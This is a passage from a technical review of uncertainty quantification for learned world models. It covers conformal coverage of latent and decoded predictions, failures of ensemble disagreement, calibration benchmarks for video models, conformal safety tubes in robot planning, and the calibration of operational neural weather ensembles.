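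Engineers usually decode the latent set instead, which can lose coverage. Suppose the latent set contains the code of the true next frame and decodes to positions from 1.20 to 1.26 m. The true frame's code decodes to 1.25 m, but the cart is at 1.31 m, outside the interval. Engineers can correct for this by measuring the decoder's error separately. If that error is at most 7 cm with probability 95%, and the latent set also has 95% coverage, then widening the interval by 7 cm on each side, to 1.13 to 1.33 m, gives at least 90% coverage.

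Accurate decoding does not show that the latent predictions are accurate. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) requires the latent code predicted for a transition to match the code obtained by encoding its real result. In its tests on a simulated cart-pole, decoding stayed accurate and reward could stay high even after latent rollouts had become unreliable.

### Separating encoding error from dynamics error

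In *Uncertainty Quantification for Reduced-Order Surrogate Models Applied to Cloud Microphysics*, Katona, de Jong and Gunawardena (2025) calibrated a separate conformal set for each source of error. Their model approximates a detailed simulation of how cloud droplets merge into rain, using less computation. An encoder compresses a distribution over 64 droplet sizes into three numbers, and the model adds the total mass of water as a fourth. Simple equations with no action inputs predict how these four numbers change over ten minutes, and a decoder turns them back into a distribution over droplet sizes.

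The table shows the average coverage of nominal 90% sets. The last column uses a cross-validation method that retrains the model 20 times.

| Error | What it compares | Split conformal | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | True state with its own code, decoded | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| Latent dynamics | Code of the true later state with the predicted code | 88.2% | 95.2% |
| End-to-end | True later state with the predicted code, decoded | 87.4% | 90.6% |

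The split conformal coverage is slightly low, but chance could explain this. With about 124 samples each for calibration and testing, the observed coverage of a single interval has a standard deviation of almost 4 percentage points.

The reconstruction intervals stayed about the same width over time. The latent sets grew quickly at first and then more slowly, while the end-to-end intervals widened almost linearly. Katona and colleagues conclude that a better autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) would probably help more than better latent dynamics. The widths only partly support this. Since reconstruction error stayed constant, the growth in end-to-end error must come from the predicted codes or from how the decoder responds to them.

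The end-to-end sets are the most useful for a planner because they refer to the physical state and need no union bound. However, each set covers a single droplet size at a single time, and the study does not measure how often all 64 sizes lie inside their intervals at once. Building end-to-end sets for a robot also requires recordings of its true physical state, which a camera alone doesn't provide.

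### Disagreement in recurrent latent models

Methods such as MACURA stop or penalise rollouts when ensemble members disagree. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement is still a useful warning in recurrent state-space models, the latent models behind the Dreamer family of reinforcement learning algorithms. The latent state in these models combines a memory of the past with a random part that represents what the memory cannot determine. The model normally uses each new image to correct this state, but in an imagined rollout it has only its own predictions.

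Berger and colleagues trained the model on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, making a one-legged robot hop, and making a two-legged robot run. They used five random seeds per task and repeated the experiments with a second version of the model that had discrete codes. They also trained five extra networks to predict the next code and used the disagreement among them as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

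For each trained model, the team treated the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each state. A decoder converted the codes into body positions, and the team replayed the same actions in the simulator to find the true positions.

Physical error grew during imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the predicted and true positions continued to move apart. When the model received real images along the way, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

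Berger and colleagues explain this with an attractor, a region of latent space that draws rollouts towards it. Suppose the cart's latent code is its speed, and nearly all the training data are at about 1 m/s. A rollout starts at 3 m/s, and the real cart keeps that speed. The network had little training data near 3 m/s, so at each step its prediction moves 20% of the remaining distance towards 1 m/s. After ten steps it predicts 1.21 m/s, an error of 1.79 m/s. If the networks' disagreement is proportional to the distance from 1 m/s, it has dropped by 89%. The networks agree because 1.21 m/s is close to their training data, even though the real cart is still moving at 3 m/s.

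For comparison, the team also examined an ensemble on physical states, which behaved differently. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, and disagreement among its members stayed high as the error grew.

The attractor can also make a policy look better than it is. Predicted rewards in imagined rollouts were systematically higher than the rewards from the same actions in the simulator, probably because much of the training data comes from a policy that already performs well, so the familiar regions also have high reward. Dreamer trains its policy on such rollouts, so it could reinforce behaviour that does not work in reality.

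The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence that disagreement and error diverge. It consists of two-dimensional plots of the codes from the best training run on each task, which Berger and colleagues call "observations rather than definitive findings". They have no formal account of the mechanism and only suspect that it comes from how these models learn their codes. The decoder's errors also affect the measured positions. Because the team chose the unfamiliar starts for their extreme disagreement, part of the later fall in disagreement could be regression to the mean, although that would not explain the growing physical error.

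*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement in latent models to exclude unreliable imagined rollouts from training, and reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. Such a filter can catch a rollout while it is in an unfamiliar region but may miss it once it has returned to a familiar one.

### Disagreement when the physics change

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a related failure in DINO-WM, the model from the Franka study. They trained three predictors of the next image features on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A small network converted the features into positions, so they could compare the predictors' disagreement with the error in the block's position.

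For one-step predictions under familiar conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with physical error. Over imagined rollouts, the correlation fell almost to zero. Khan and Šiljak then changed the physics partway through a run and let the model see real frames before each one-step prediction. The table shows how much each quantity differed from its value in an identical run with unchanged physics. The middle column is the difference between the predicted features and those of the actual frame.

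| Change | Physical error | Observed feature error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the step where it happens | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

No model could have predicted the shove, but disagreement was still below normal two steps later, when the displaced block was in view. A change in lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

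This appears to happen because the predictors use the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes. On a slippery floor, all three still predict that a push will move the block the usual distance, and a larger ensemble would make the same error. The observed feature error does change, which supports monitors like Cao and Bansal's, but it can be measured only after the robot has acted.

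The study covers one simulated task and only three predictors, which were trained for about 5% of the original model's training steps. However, Khan and Šiljak confirmed that the fully trained public model also ignores the block's response.

### Testing video models against known odds

Video models can generate realistic scenes from an image and a text prompt. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) observes that rollouts can stay visually fluent while drifting from the true dynamics. A model may also assign the wrong probabilities to outcomes even if every video it generates is plausible. For example, if it shows a die landing on five in every video, we can't detect the error from any single video.

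Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*, tested six video models on nine scenes whose odds are known. For each scene, they gave the models the same first frame and prompt and generated 32 videos with different random seeds. A separate AI model identified the outcome of each video, and its answers matched human labels for 94% of a sample of 162.

The benchmark has two main measures. Scorability is the share of videos with a clear outcome, such as a ball that comes to rest in one bin. Calibration error, calculated only from those videos, is the total variation distance between the observed outcome frequencies and the true odds. With Google's Veo 3.1, all 32 dice landed on the same face, so scorability was 100% and calibration error was 5/6, or 0.83.

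Of the 54 combinations of model and scene, 44 had enough clear outcomes for a statistical test, and 28 of these were significantly miscalibrated after correcting for multiple tests. The last column of the table gives the smallest distance that the test would detect at least 80% of the time if all 32 videos had clear outcomes.

| Scene | True odds | Miscalibrated cases | Detectable distance |
|---|---|---|---|
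| Ball at a fork | 1/2 each | 2 of 6 | 0.24 |
| Person at a T-junction | 1/2 each | 2 of 6 | 0.24 |
| Roulette colour | 18/37 red, 18/37 black, 1/37 green | 3 of 6 | 0.12 |
| Suit of a card | 1/4 each | 4 of 4 | 0.26 |
| Die | 1/6 each | 6 of 6 | 0.26 |
| Lottery ball | 1/20 each | 4 of 6 | 0.22 |
| Ball falling through pegs, realistic | Binomial, 11 bins | 3 of 5 | 0.49 |
| Ball falling through pegs, animated | Binomial, 11 bins | 4 of 5 | 0.49 |
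| Double pendulum | 1/2 each | None testable | – |

The most common error was to put too much probability on a few outcomes. In the peg scenes, for example, most models dropped the ball into the middle bin far more often than the correct 25%. Such rollouts vary too little, so a planner that relied on them could miss a dangerous outcome. But the models sometimes generated rare outcomes too often. In roulette, five of the six produced too many green results, and three of those landed on green about 14% of the time instead of 2.7%.

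No model was best across all scenes. The double pendulum defeated all six, because the rods bent, broke or multiplied in nearly every video.

### What 32 videos can show

A case can pass the test without being calibrated. If a model sends the ball left 60% of the time at the fork, a test with 32 videos detects this only about 12% of the time. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 200 videos. In the peg scenes, a model could misplace almost half of the probability and still have a fair chance of passing. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore treat the 16 cases that passed as inconclusive.

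The distances are also hard to compare between scenes, because random variation makes them positive even for a perfect model. With 32 videos, a perfect model would have an average distance of 0.07 at the fork and 0.32 in the lottery. The problem is worse when few videos have clear outcomes. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super had a distance of 0.70 in the lottery, but only seven of its videos had clear outcomes. Even if all seven had shown different numbers, the distance would have been 0.65, so this result is almost no evidence about the model's calibration.

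Sadeghi and colleagues also varied Cosmos3-Super's guidance scale, which controls how closely a video follows its prompt. At the highest setting, every die had a clear result, but the distance was 0.51. At the lowest, only 66% of the videos had a clear result, and the distance was 0.17, about what a perfect model would get with so few usable videos. At least in this scene, part of the miscalibration therefore comes from the choice of guidance scale.

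A second benchmark, *PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), supports the main result with more data. It tested eleven models on 50 scenes with 50 videos each. In the 25 scenes with known odds, the average distance ranged from 0.21 for Cosmos3-Super to 0.43 for Alibaba's HappyHorse. Pu and colleagues also changed some scenes in ways that should alter the odds, such as tilting a pencil before it falls. The models' outcomes shifted too little or in the wrong direction. Irrelevant text in the picture also changed the outcomes. These errors matter because a planner needs the predicted odds to change correctly when it considers a different action.

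Both benchmarks mainly test aleatoric uncertainty in simple, fixed scenes. They do not show whether a model can detect unfamiliar situations, and neither tests sequences of robot actions.

### Training a video model to state its confidence

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced C3, which adds a confidence estimate to a video model for robots. The video model predicts a latent video from the first frame and the robot's actions. A second network, the probe, takes the model's internal features as input and outputs the probability that each element of the latent video has an error below a chosen threshold. Training uses proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score. C3 turns the probabilities into a heat map that marks doubtful regions, such as an object that appears from nowhere in the robot's gripper.

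Mei and colleagues tested C3 on two sets of robot recordings, Bridge and DROID. On 83 DROID test runs, C3's confidence differed from the observed accuracy by 7 percentage points on average and by 17 in the worst bin. They also recorded 50 runs on a real robot with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or attachments to the gripper. On those runs, the average difference was 10 points and the difference in the worst bin was again 17.

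C3 was less good at ranking errors. On Bridge, the correlation between confidence and error, which would ideally be strongly negative, was −0.37 for a version with one fixed threshold and −0.17 for the version that accepts any threshold. Generating several videos and measuring how much they varied did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.42 between variation and error, but took more computation.

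The tests with unfamiliar conditions mostly changed how the scene looked. Mei and colleagues chose gripper attachments that would not noticeably alter the robot's movement, so the tests do not show how C3 would respond to a slippery table or a worn motor. Khan and Šiljak's results suggest that such changes are harder to detect.

C3 has no finite-sample coverage guarantee. Its confidence is provably calibrated if training finds the optimal probe, and Mei and colleagues note that their theoretical guarantees hold only within the training distribution. A confidence map gives a separate probability for each element, not a set for the whole frame. An engineer could use the map to scale a conformal score, but the resulting guarantee would apply only to codes.

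In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) train an ensemble to predict video frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, using videos without recorded actions. An extra term in the training loss encourages the predicted variance to grow with that distance. After further training on control tasks, the model outperformed earlier methods on three groups of simulated benchmarks. The abstract describes the uncertainty as reliable but gives no calibration error, test under distribution shift or coverage guarantee.

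Variance that grows with the horizon can still be miscalibrated, because it can grow too fast or too slowly. Sometimes it should shrink. If the cart brakes to a stop, its velocity after three seconds is easier to predict than its velocity after one.

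## Closed-loop trials of conformal sets in planning and control

When a planner uses conformal sets to choose actions, its choices determine which predictions the sets have to cover. Several recent closed-loop systems calibrate the sets using a learned model's errors on recorded data, propagate the sets forward in time, and accept or reject actions based on what the sets contain. In trials, robots usually broke their safety constraints less often with such sets than without them. But some of the coverage theorems assume that errors under the planner are exchangeable with errors in the calibration data, and measuring how often robots break constraints does not test that assumption.

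In PlanCP (2023), an early case, Sun, Jiang and colleagues calibrated whole trajectories from a diffusion model, a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise. PlanCP's guarantee applies to new trajectories that are exchangeable with the expert trajectories in the calibration set.

### SLS²: planning from pixels

*Pixels to Proofs* introduced SLS² in June 2026. An encoder compresses each camera image into 5 or 12 numbers, depending on the task. The latent state also contains the change in these numbers since the previous image, so it carries some information about velocity. A small network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The method then works as follows:

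1. Record the errors e between predicted and actual latent states. Fit a covariance matrix Σ to half of them.
2. Compute the score eᵀΣ⁻¹e for the other half. Let q be the conformal threshold for coverage of 1 − δ/T, where T is the number of steps to plan and δ is the permitted probability of failure over all of them. The error set is the ellipsoid of all e with eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ q.
3. Fit a second ellipsoid that contains 90% of the latent states in the calibration data. This is the in-distribution region.
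4. Train a classifier to score latent states for safety, using labelled images. Choose a threshold η that most held-out unsafe images fail to reach.
5. At every time step, look for a plan whose reachable states all lie in the in-distribution region and score at least η, whatever errors from the ellipsoid occur. Carry out the first action, then plan again.

Dividing δ by T is a union bound. For δ = 0.1 and T = 10, each ellipsoid needs 99% coverage.

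The planner finds the reachable states with system level synthesis, which optimises the plan and the controller's feedback corrections together. The matrix Φ_{k,j} describes how an error at step j affects the latent state at step k after these corrections. The reachable tube at step k is the planned state plus the sum of the ellipsoids Φ_{k,j}B for all earlier steps j, where B is the unit ball.

Feedback can stop the tube from growing, much as a Lipschitz constant below 1 does. If the controller halves the cart's existing deviation at every step, new errors of up to 1 cm per step never add up to more than 2 cm.

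### What the theorem assumes

The theorem states that the latent state stays inside the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Its main assumption is that the score of the closed-loop error at each step is exchangeable with the calibration scores. In the experiments, the calibration data came from other controllers: a trained policy for one task, a scripted planner for another and random waypoints for the third. SLS² instead chooses actions by optimising through the learned model, so its errors are not guaranteed to follow the same distribution as the calibration errors.

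The in-distribution region reduces this problem by keeping the planner away from states unlike any in the data, but it does not control how often the planner visits each state inside the region or whether it takes the same actions there as the original controller. If the planner spent more time than the original controller on the rough stretch of the cart's track, it would satisfy the constraint, but coverage would still fall.

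The calibration errors may also be too small. The paper's main text describes the calibration transitions as held out, but according to its appendix they come from "the same expert rollouts used to train the models". If the dynamics network was trained on the calibration transitions themselves, it will make larger errors on new ones.

Three further conditions limit what the theorem says about a real run:

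- **Linear dynamics.** The tube calculation replaces the network with a linear approximation around the plan. The error ellipsoid does not include the error of this approximation.
- **A single tube.** The tubes in the experiments span 5 or 10 steps, at most half a second. A run can last 100 steps, and the controller replans at each one. With a 1% chance of an error outside the ellipsoid at each step, the union bound over 100 steps guarantees nothing.
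- **The classifier.** The theorem covers the latent state, not the physical constraint. The threshold η catches a stated share of randomly sampled unsafe images, but the planner visits only states that the classifier accepts. Any unsafe state in its plans is therefore one that the classifier has missed.

The experiments also used a weak guarantee for one task, with a permitted miss rate α of 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the other two. The paper does not specify whether α applies to the whole tube or to each step. If it applies to the whole tube, the theorem guarantees only 60% coverage on that task. If it applies to each step, the union bound over ten steps gives no coverage guarantee for the whole tube.

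### What 35 trials show

*Pixels to Proofs* tested safety on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must avoid a range of joint angles. In Cube, a robot must move a block without lifting its gripper above 9 cm. In Rope, two arms must carry a rope over an obstacle. The table shows the share of trials without a violation. The versions without tubes enforce the same classifier threshold on the planned states but leave no margin for model error.

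| Task | SLS² | 95% interval for SLS² | Without tubes | Without tubes or in-distribution region | No safety constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100% | 90–100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94.29% | 81–99% | 30.56% | 25% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 90–100% | 69.44% | 77.78% | 54.29% |

The intervals are Clopper-Pearson, computed from 35 trials per task. With no failures in 35 trials, the lower end is 90%, the safety rate p for which p³⁵ = 0.025. A controller that fails once in 20 runs on average has a 17% chance of passing all 35 trials. The two failures on Cube are compatible with a true failure rate from 0.7% to 19%. To show with 95% confidence that a controller is safe in at least 99% of runs, an engineer needs 299 trials without a failure.

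The trials show that the tubes helped on Cube and Rope. On Cube, SLS² was safe in 33 of 35 trials, while the version without tubes was safe in about 11 of 36 (the paper states 35 trials per task, but some of its percentages match 36). On Rope, the counts were 35 of 35 and 28 of 36, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Reacher provides no evidence either way, because the versions without tubes never violated the constraint. The in-distribution region made no clear difference by itself.

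The extra margin had small drawbacks. On Rope, SLS² reached the goal in 31 of 35 trials, while the planner without safety constraints always reached it but hit the obstacle in almost half of its trials. Planning on this task took about 0.65 seconds per step with tubes and 0.60 without. The project also ran the rope task on real robot arms, but only with the planner without tubes.

### Conformal reachability for a trained policy

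*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses separate sets to shape a policy and to verify it. Its method, ReCORS, works with measured states instead of images and trains the policy and a dynamics model together. Each round collects new runs with the current policy and refines the model on them. A small network estimates how wide the error intervals should be, and training penalises the policy when a predicted interval reaches into an unsafe region. The horizon grows as the policy becomes safer.

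The estimated intervals carry no guarantee, since the policy has learned to exploit them. Ma and colleagues therefore compute new thresholds for verification from 1,000 runs. They calibrate on the errors of complete rollouts and combine the time steps with either a union bound or the weights of Cleaveland and colleagues. If the calibration runs follow the final policy from randomly drawn starting states, they are exchangeable with its future runs. The guarantee then holds even though the policy was trained against the estimated intervals, because the final thresholds were not used in training.

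The last stage draws N = 2,000 new starting states and checks for how many of them, |V|, the predicted sets avoid every unsafe state. The theorem gives the lower bound

Pr(safe run) ≥ (|V|/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

With the paper's values of α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is at most 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 83%, even if all 2,000 starting states pass.

The proof assumes that the conformal guarantee holds at every fixed starting state. Split conformal prediction does not provide this conditional coverage, but its marginal coverage is enough for a slightly weaker bound. If a share x of starting states have safe sets and at most a share α of runs leave their sets, then at least x − α of runs are safe. The two bounds are close when x is close to 1. For x = 0.95 and α = 0.1, the bound drops from 85.5% to 85%.

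In tests on seven simulated tasks, ReCORS generally gave the strongest combination of verified safety and reward. On a task that balances a pole on a cart, five competing methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second, while ReCORS guaranteed a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps. On the drone tasks, some competitors were verifiably safe for just as long as ReCORS, but only because their drones hardly moved.

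Testing the policy directly could give a much stronger bound. If the policy stayed safe in all 1,000 calibration runs, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence, without using a model, that it is safe in at least 99.7% of runs of that length. The conformal analysis is still useful because it gives the training process something to optimise and lets an engineer check a newly forbidden region without new runs, provided the policy does not react to the change. On a real machine, both approaches require many runs of the final policy before they give any guarantee.

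### Verifying a controller that uses a camera

Exchangeability is easiest to justify when the controller is fixed before calibration and the sets do not affect its actions. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. They assume that the equations of motion are known and that a neural network controls the system from camera images. The mapping from physical state to camera image is unknown, so their world model predicts the image from the state.

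Earlier camera models also took random numbers as input to vary the images. A verifier then has to choose a range for numbers with no physical meaning, and a wide range makes the reachable sets very large. The deterministic model removes these inputs. Its training loss penalises wrong pixels, with more weight on dark regions, which usually contain the important objects. The loss also penalises any difference between the controller's action on the generated image and its action on the real one.

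The verifier starts from a set of states and computes every image the model could generate from them, every action the controller could take in response, and every state that could follow. It repeats this for each step. Conformal prediction then bounds how far a real trajectory deviates from the one with generated images. Expanding the sets of reachable states by this bound gives a tube that contains the real trajectory with probability at least 1 − α.

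The guarantee is marginal and requires new runs to start from the same distribution as the calibration runs and use the same camera and controller. On three simulated benchmarks (balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill and swinging up a pendulum), Geng and colleagues obtained much tighter reachable sets than a method with random inputs did.

### Safety filters that detect unfamiliar predictions

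A latent safety filter overrides the policy controlling a robot when the world model predicts that failure will soon be unavoidable. The filter can miss a hazard if the model's training data contained nothing like it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore treats unfamiliar predictions as failures too. Its method trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state and counts a prediction as unfamiliar if the members' disagreement exceeds a conformal threshold.

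The calibration covers whole trajectories, so with a chosen probability, a new trajectory from the training distribution has at most a small share of steps above the threshold. This guarantee limits only false alarms, and even an infinite threshold, which would never raise an alarm, would satisfy it. No theorem limits how many dangerous predictions fall below the threshold, and in latent models disagreement can drop while the physical error grows. Seo and colleagues claim assurance only for this component, not for the safety of the whole robot.

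The filter was tested on 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The robot failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with the new filter. The new filter also caused more timeouts (8% instead of 1%). Replacing its disagreement measure with one that mixed in aleatoric uncertainty reduced failures to 18% but raised timeouts to 28%.

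### Calibrating a latent disturbance

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (October 2026) introduced LUCID, a method that plans against an adversary that alters the world model's predictions. The adversary can replace the predicted distribution over next latent states with any distribution whose Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from it, a measure of how much the two differ, is within a fixed limit. A second limit excludes latent states that look unlike the training data. Both limits are conformal thresholds on the largest value in each calibration trajectory.

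This set has the form of a credal set, but the calibration makes it behave like a prediction set. The score compares the model's prediction with the encoder's distribution after seeing the next image. Suppose the model correctly assigns equal probability to heads and tails for a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the encoder puts all its probability on heads, and the divergence is ln 2. A set with that radius also contains the distribution that always gives tails, so the planner must prepare for tails on every flip.

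This caution is intentional. One experiment tested whether the set was the right size, using a simulated car for which the true worst case can be computed. The world model receives only images of the car. The experiment compared the states that each version flagged as unsafe with the states from which the worst disturbance leads to a collision. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of unsafe states the filter missed, and the second is the share of safe states it wrongly flagged.

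| Set | Steering randomly reversed | Position randomly pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated radius | 13.6% / 1.1% | 27.1% / 0.1% |
| Calibrated | 4.6% / 3.7% | 6.6% / 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 2.2% / 12.6% | 0.7% / 73.3% |
| Calibrated, without the limit on unfamiliar states | 0.1% / 38.1% | 0% / 75.9% |

The calibrated radius gave the best balance for both disturbances. The last row shows that a set can be too large even when its radius has the intended coverage, because the set can include latent states that no real image would produce.

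LUCID also worked in tests with a real robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The team replayed 50 recorded action sequences on each of three spatula surfaces, and LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. When the robot used LUCID to choose between candidate actions, its success rate rose from 35% to 70%, though each method had only 20 trials.

The method's theory shows that the adversary's worst case never overestimates safety if the true latent dynamics lie in the set. Conformal calibration does not guarantee that they do for every state and action, and LUCID enforces its limits only through penalties during training. The paper notes that the adversary steers imagined rollouts away from the calibration data, which may weaken coverage further.

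### Why a safety rate is not a coverage rate

Suppose the cart drives along the middle of a track with walls 50 cm away on either side. Its planner uses a tube with a 10 cm radius, but the cart drifts 20 cm from the plan in every run. Every run is safe even though the tube's coverage is zero. If the next task requires the cart to pass 15 cm from a post, the planner will use the same tube and accept a path that leads to a collision.

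A tube can also have good coverage in a system that often fails. If the cart stays inside its tube in 95% of runs but the classifier mistakes a glass door for open space, the cart can follow its plan exactly and still crash. The two failures of SLS² on Cube could have come from an error outside the ellipsoid, the linear approximation or the classifier. Each cause needs a different correction, but we can't tell them apart from the safety rate.

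Success rates measure a controller's performance on the tested tasks, including the effects of any slack in the constraints and any corrections from replanning. They are good evidence that a margin for model error helps, but they don't measure whether the margin holds with its stated probability. *Pixels to Proofs* shows a rope trajectory inside its tube but does not report how often trajectories stay inside.

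Part of this measurement would need no new trials. After each action, the encoder computes the actual latent state, so an engineer can check whether the one-step error was inside the ellipsoid. Thirty-five trials of 80 steps would give 2,800 checks, but only 35 independent runs. Testing a whole tube takes more work because SLS² replans after each action. The engineer would have to let the robot follow some plans, with their feedback corrections, for all 5 or 10 steps, and count how often the latent state stayed inside the tube throughout.

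## The operational record of neural weather ensembles

Neural weather models are learned dynamics models that forecasting centres run several times a day and check against the real weather. A model predicts the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, then feeds each prediction back in as input to produce a rollout of up to 15 forecast days. In the best ensembles of rollouts, the spread matches the average error at almost every lead time. These ensembles still tend to underestimate the strongest winds and heaviest rain, and no theorem guarantees their coverage.

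The state is a global grid of temperatures, winds, humidity and other variables, about 87 million numbers in one leading model. Most training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physics-based model. Thirty-eight years of six-hourly states provide about 55,000 examples. Each forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state that ECMWF produces in a similar way.

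### Three ways to produce an ensemble

The first neural weather models minimised squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm could arrive in either of two places, such a model predicts a weak storm smeared over both. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) reports that ensembles of these models tended to have too little spread.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. It starts with random noise and uses the two previous weather states to refine it, over many passes, into one possible state 12 hours ahead. Different noise leads to a different forecast. In *GenCast* (2023), Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet reported that the model's forecasts were better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

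ECMWF trains its own neural ensemble, AIFS ENS, directly on a version of the CRPS. In training, the network makes two forecasts from the same state with different internal noise. If they predict x₁ and x₂ and the outcome is y, the fair CRPS is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|).

The loss is zero if y lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise equals the distance from y to the nearer one. For an outcome of 20°C, forecasts of 18°C and 23°C give a loss of 0, while 16°C and 18°C give a loss of 2. A very wide forecast distribution doesn't lower the average loss, because two independent draws often land far from y on the same side. But if one forecast is exactly right, the other can take any value without affecting the loss. Lang and colleagues therefore mix in 5% of the ordinary CRPS.

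*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes functional generative networks (FGN), also from Google DeepMind, which perturb the network itself. FGN represents aleatoric uncertainty by feeding 32 random numbers into the network's normalisation layers at every step, and epistemic uncertainty by using four separately trained networks. Each forecast uses the same network for all 60 steps, because errors can cancel when a rollout switches between networks. FGN also trains on the CRPS and needs only one pass per step, so it produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast.

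### Systems in operation in late 2026

ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS ENS went into operation on 1 July 2025 alongside the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Version 2 of AIFS ENS replaced the first version on 12 May 2026 and produces 51 forecasts four times a day, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*. With that upgrade, ECMWF stopped running other developers' experimental models, such as Aurora and GraphCast. Google runs GenCast and FGN under the names WeatherNext Gen and WeatherNext 2.

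These systems still depend on physics-based models for their training data and starting states. ECMWF is testing an alternative in real time that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026). Outside groups also check forecasts frequently. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, for example, scores neural and physics-based forecasts every day.

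### Spread and error by lead time

Alet and colleagues tested FGN on 2023, a year held out of training. Its ratio of spread to error was close to 1 at all lead times up to 15 days, even though its training rollouts covered at most eight steps, or two days. GenCast's ratio was slightly worse over the first five to seven days. FGN's CRPS was lower than GenCast's on 99.9% of targets, by an average of 6.5%.

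Outside the tropics, the spread of AIFS ENS was often larger than its error, whereas most neural ensembles in earlier sections had too little spread. Its CRPS was 5% to 20% better than that of the IFS ensemble for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, but its spread and error matched less well for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard test variable. Lang and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from the starting states, which are taken from the IFS ensemble and include extra perturbations added to make that ensemble reliable. AIFS ENS has smaller errors, so it probably needs smaller perturbations, and first tests with a revised perturbation size improved the match.

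*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports that AIFS ENS improved on the IFS ensemble by up to 25% in ECMWF's evaluation over a full year. AIFS ENS was worse for wind near the ground and for temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 km up.

Physics-based ensembles are not perfectly calibrated either. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that, for temperature near the ground over land in 2022, the spread of the IFS ensemble was 65% to 70% of its error at short lead times and about 88% after five days. GenCast and FGN had nearly flat probability integral transform histograms, as calibrated ensembles do.

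Rank histograms can also stay nearly flat over many steps. In a research ensemble from *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the two outermost ranks together held 3.1% to 5.5% of outcomes on day 1, depending on the variable, and 4.6% to 5.2% on day 10, compared with 4% for a calibrated ensemble.

### Measured coverage and a conformal correction

Direct tests of coverage are less favourable. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts from 2022 to 2024 by GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM (a hybrid of physics and neural networks). Most prediction intervals for temperature and precipitation were too narrow, with large differences between regions.

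Ensemble size probably explains part of this. Asch and colleagues used 25 members for AIFS ENS and interpolated between them to find the 5% and 95% quantiles. With the most common interpolation formula, intervals from even a perfect 25-member ensemble would cover about 83% of outcomes instead of 90%. The reference data may also matter. Asch and colleagues compared the forecasts with ERA5, but the operational versions of GenCast and AIFS ENS had further training on ECMWF's newer analyses, which differ from ERA5 in mountains and parts of the tropics.

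The correction is a form of adaptive conformal inference that updates only once the outcome is known, which for a five-day forecast is five days later. It brought average coverage to within one percentage point of the target in days and hardly changed the CRPS.

The guarantee again covers only the long-run share of misses. The method corrects each variable, place and lead time separately and so loses the dependence between them. Coverage on days with extreme outcomes improved for temperature but only marginally for precipitation. Even a perfect forecast would show some shortfall in coverage on days selected by their outcome.

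### Extreme and record-breaking weather

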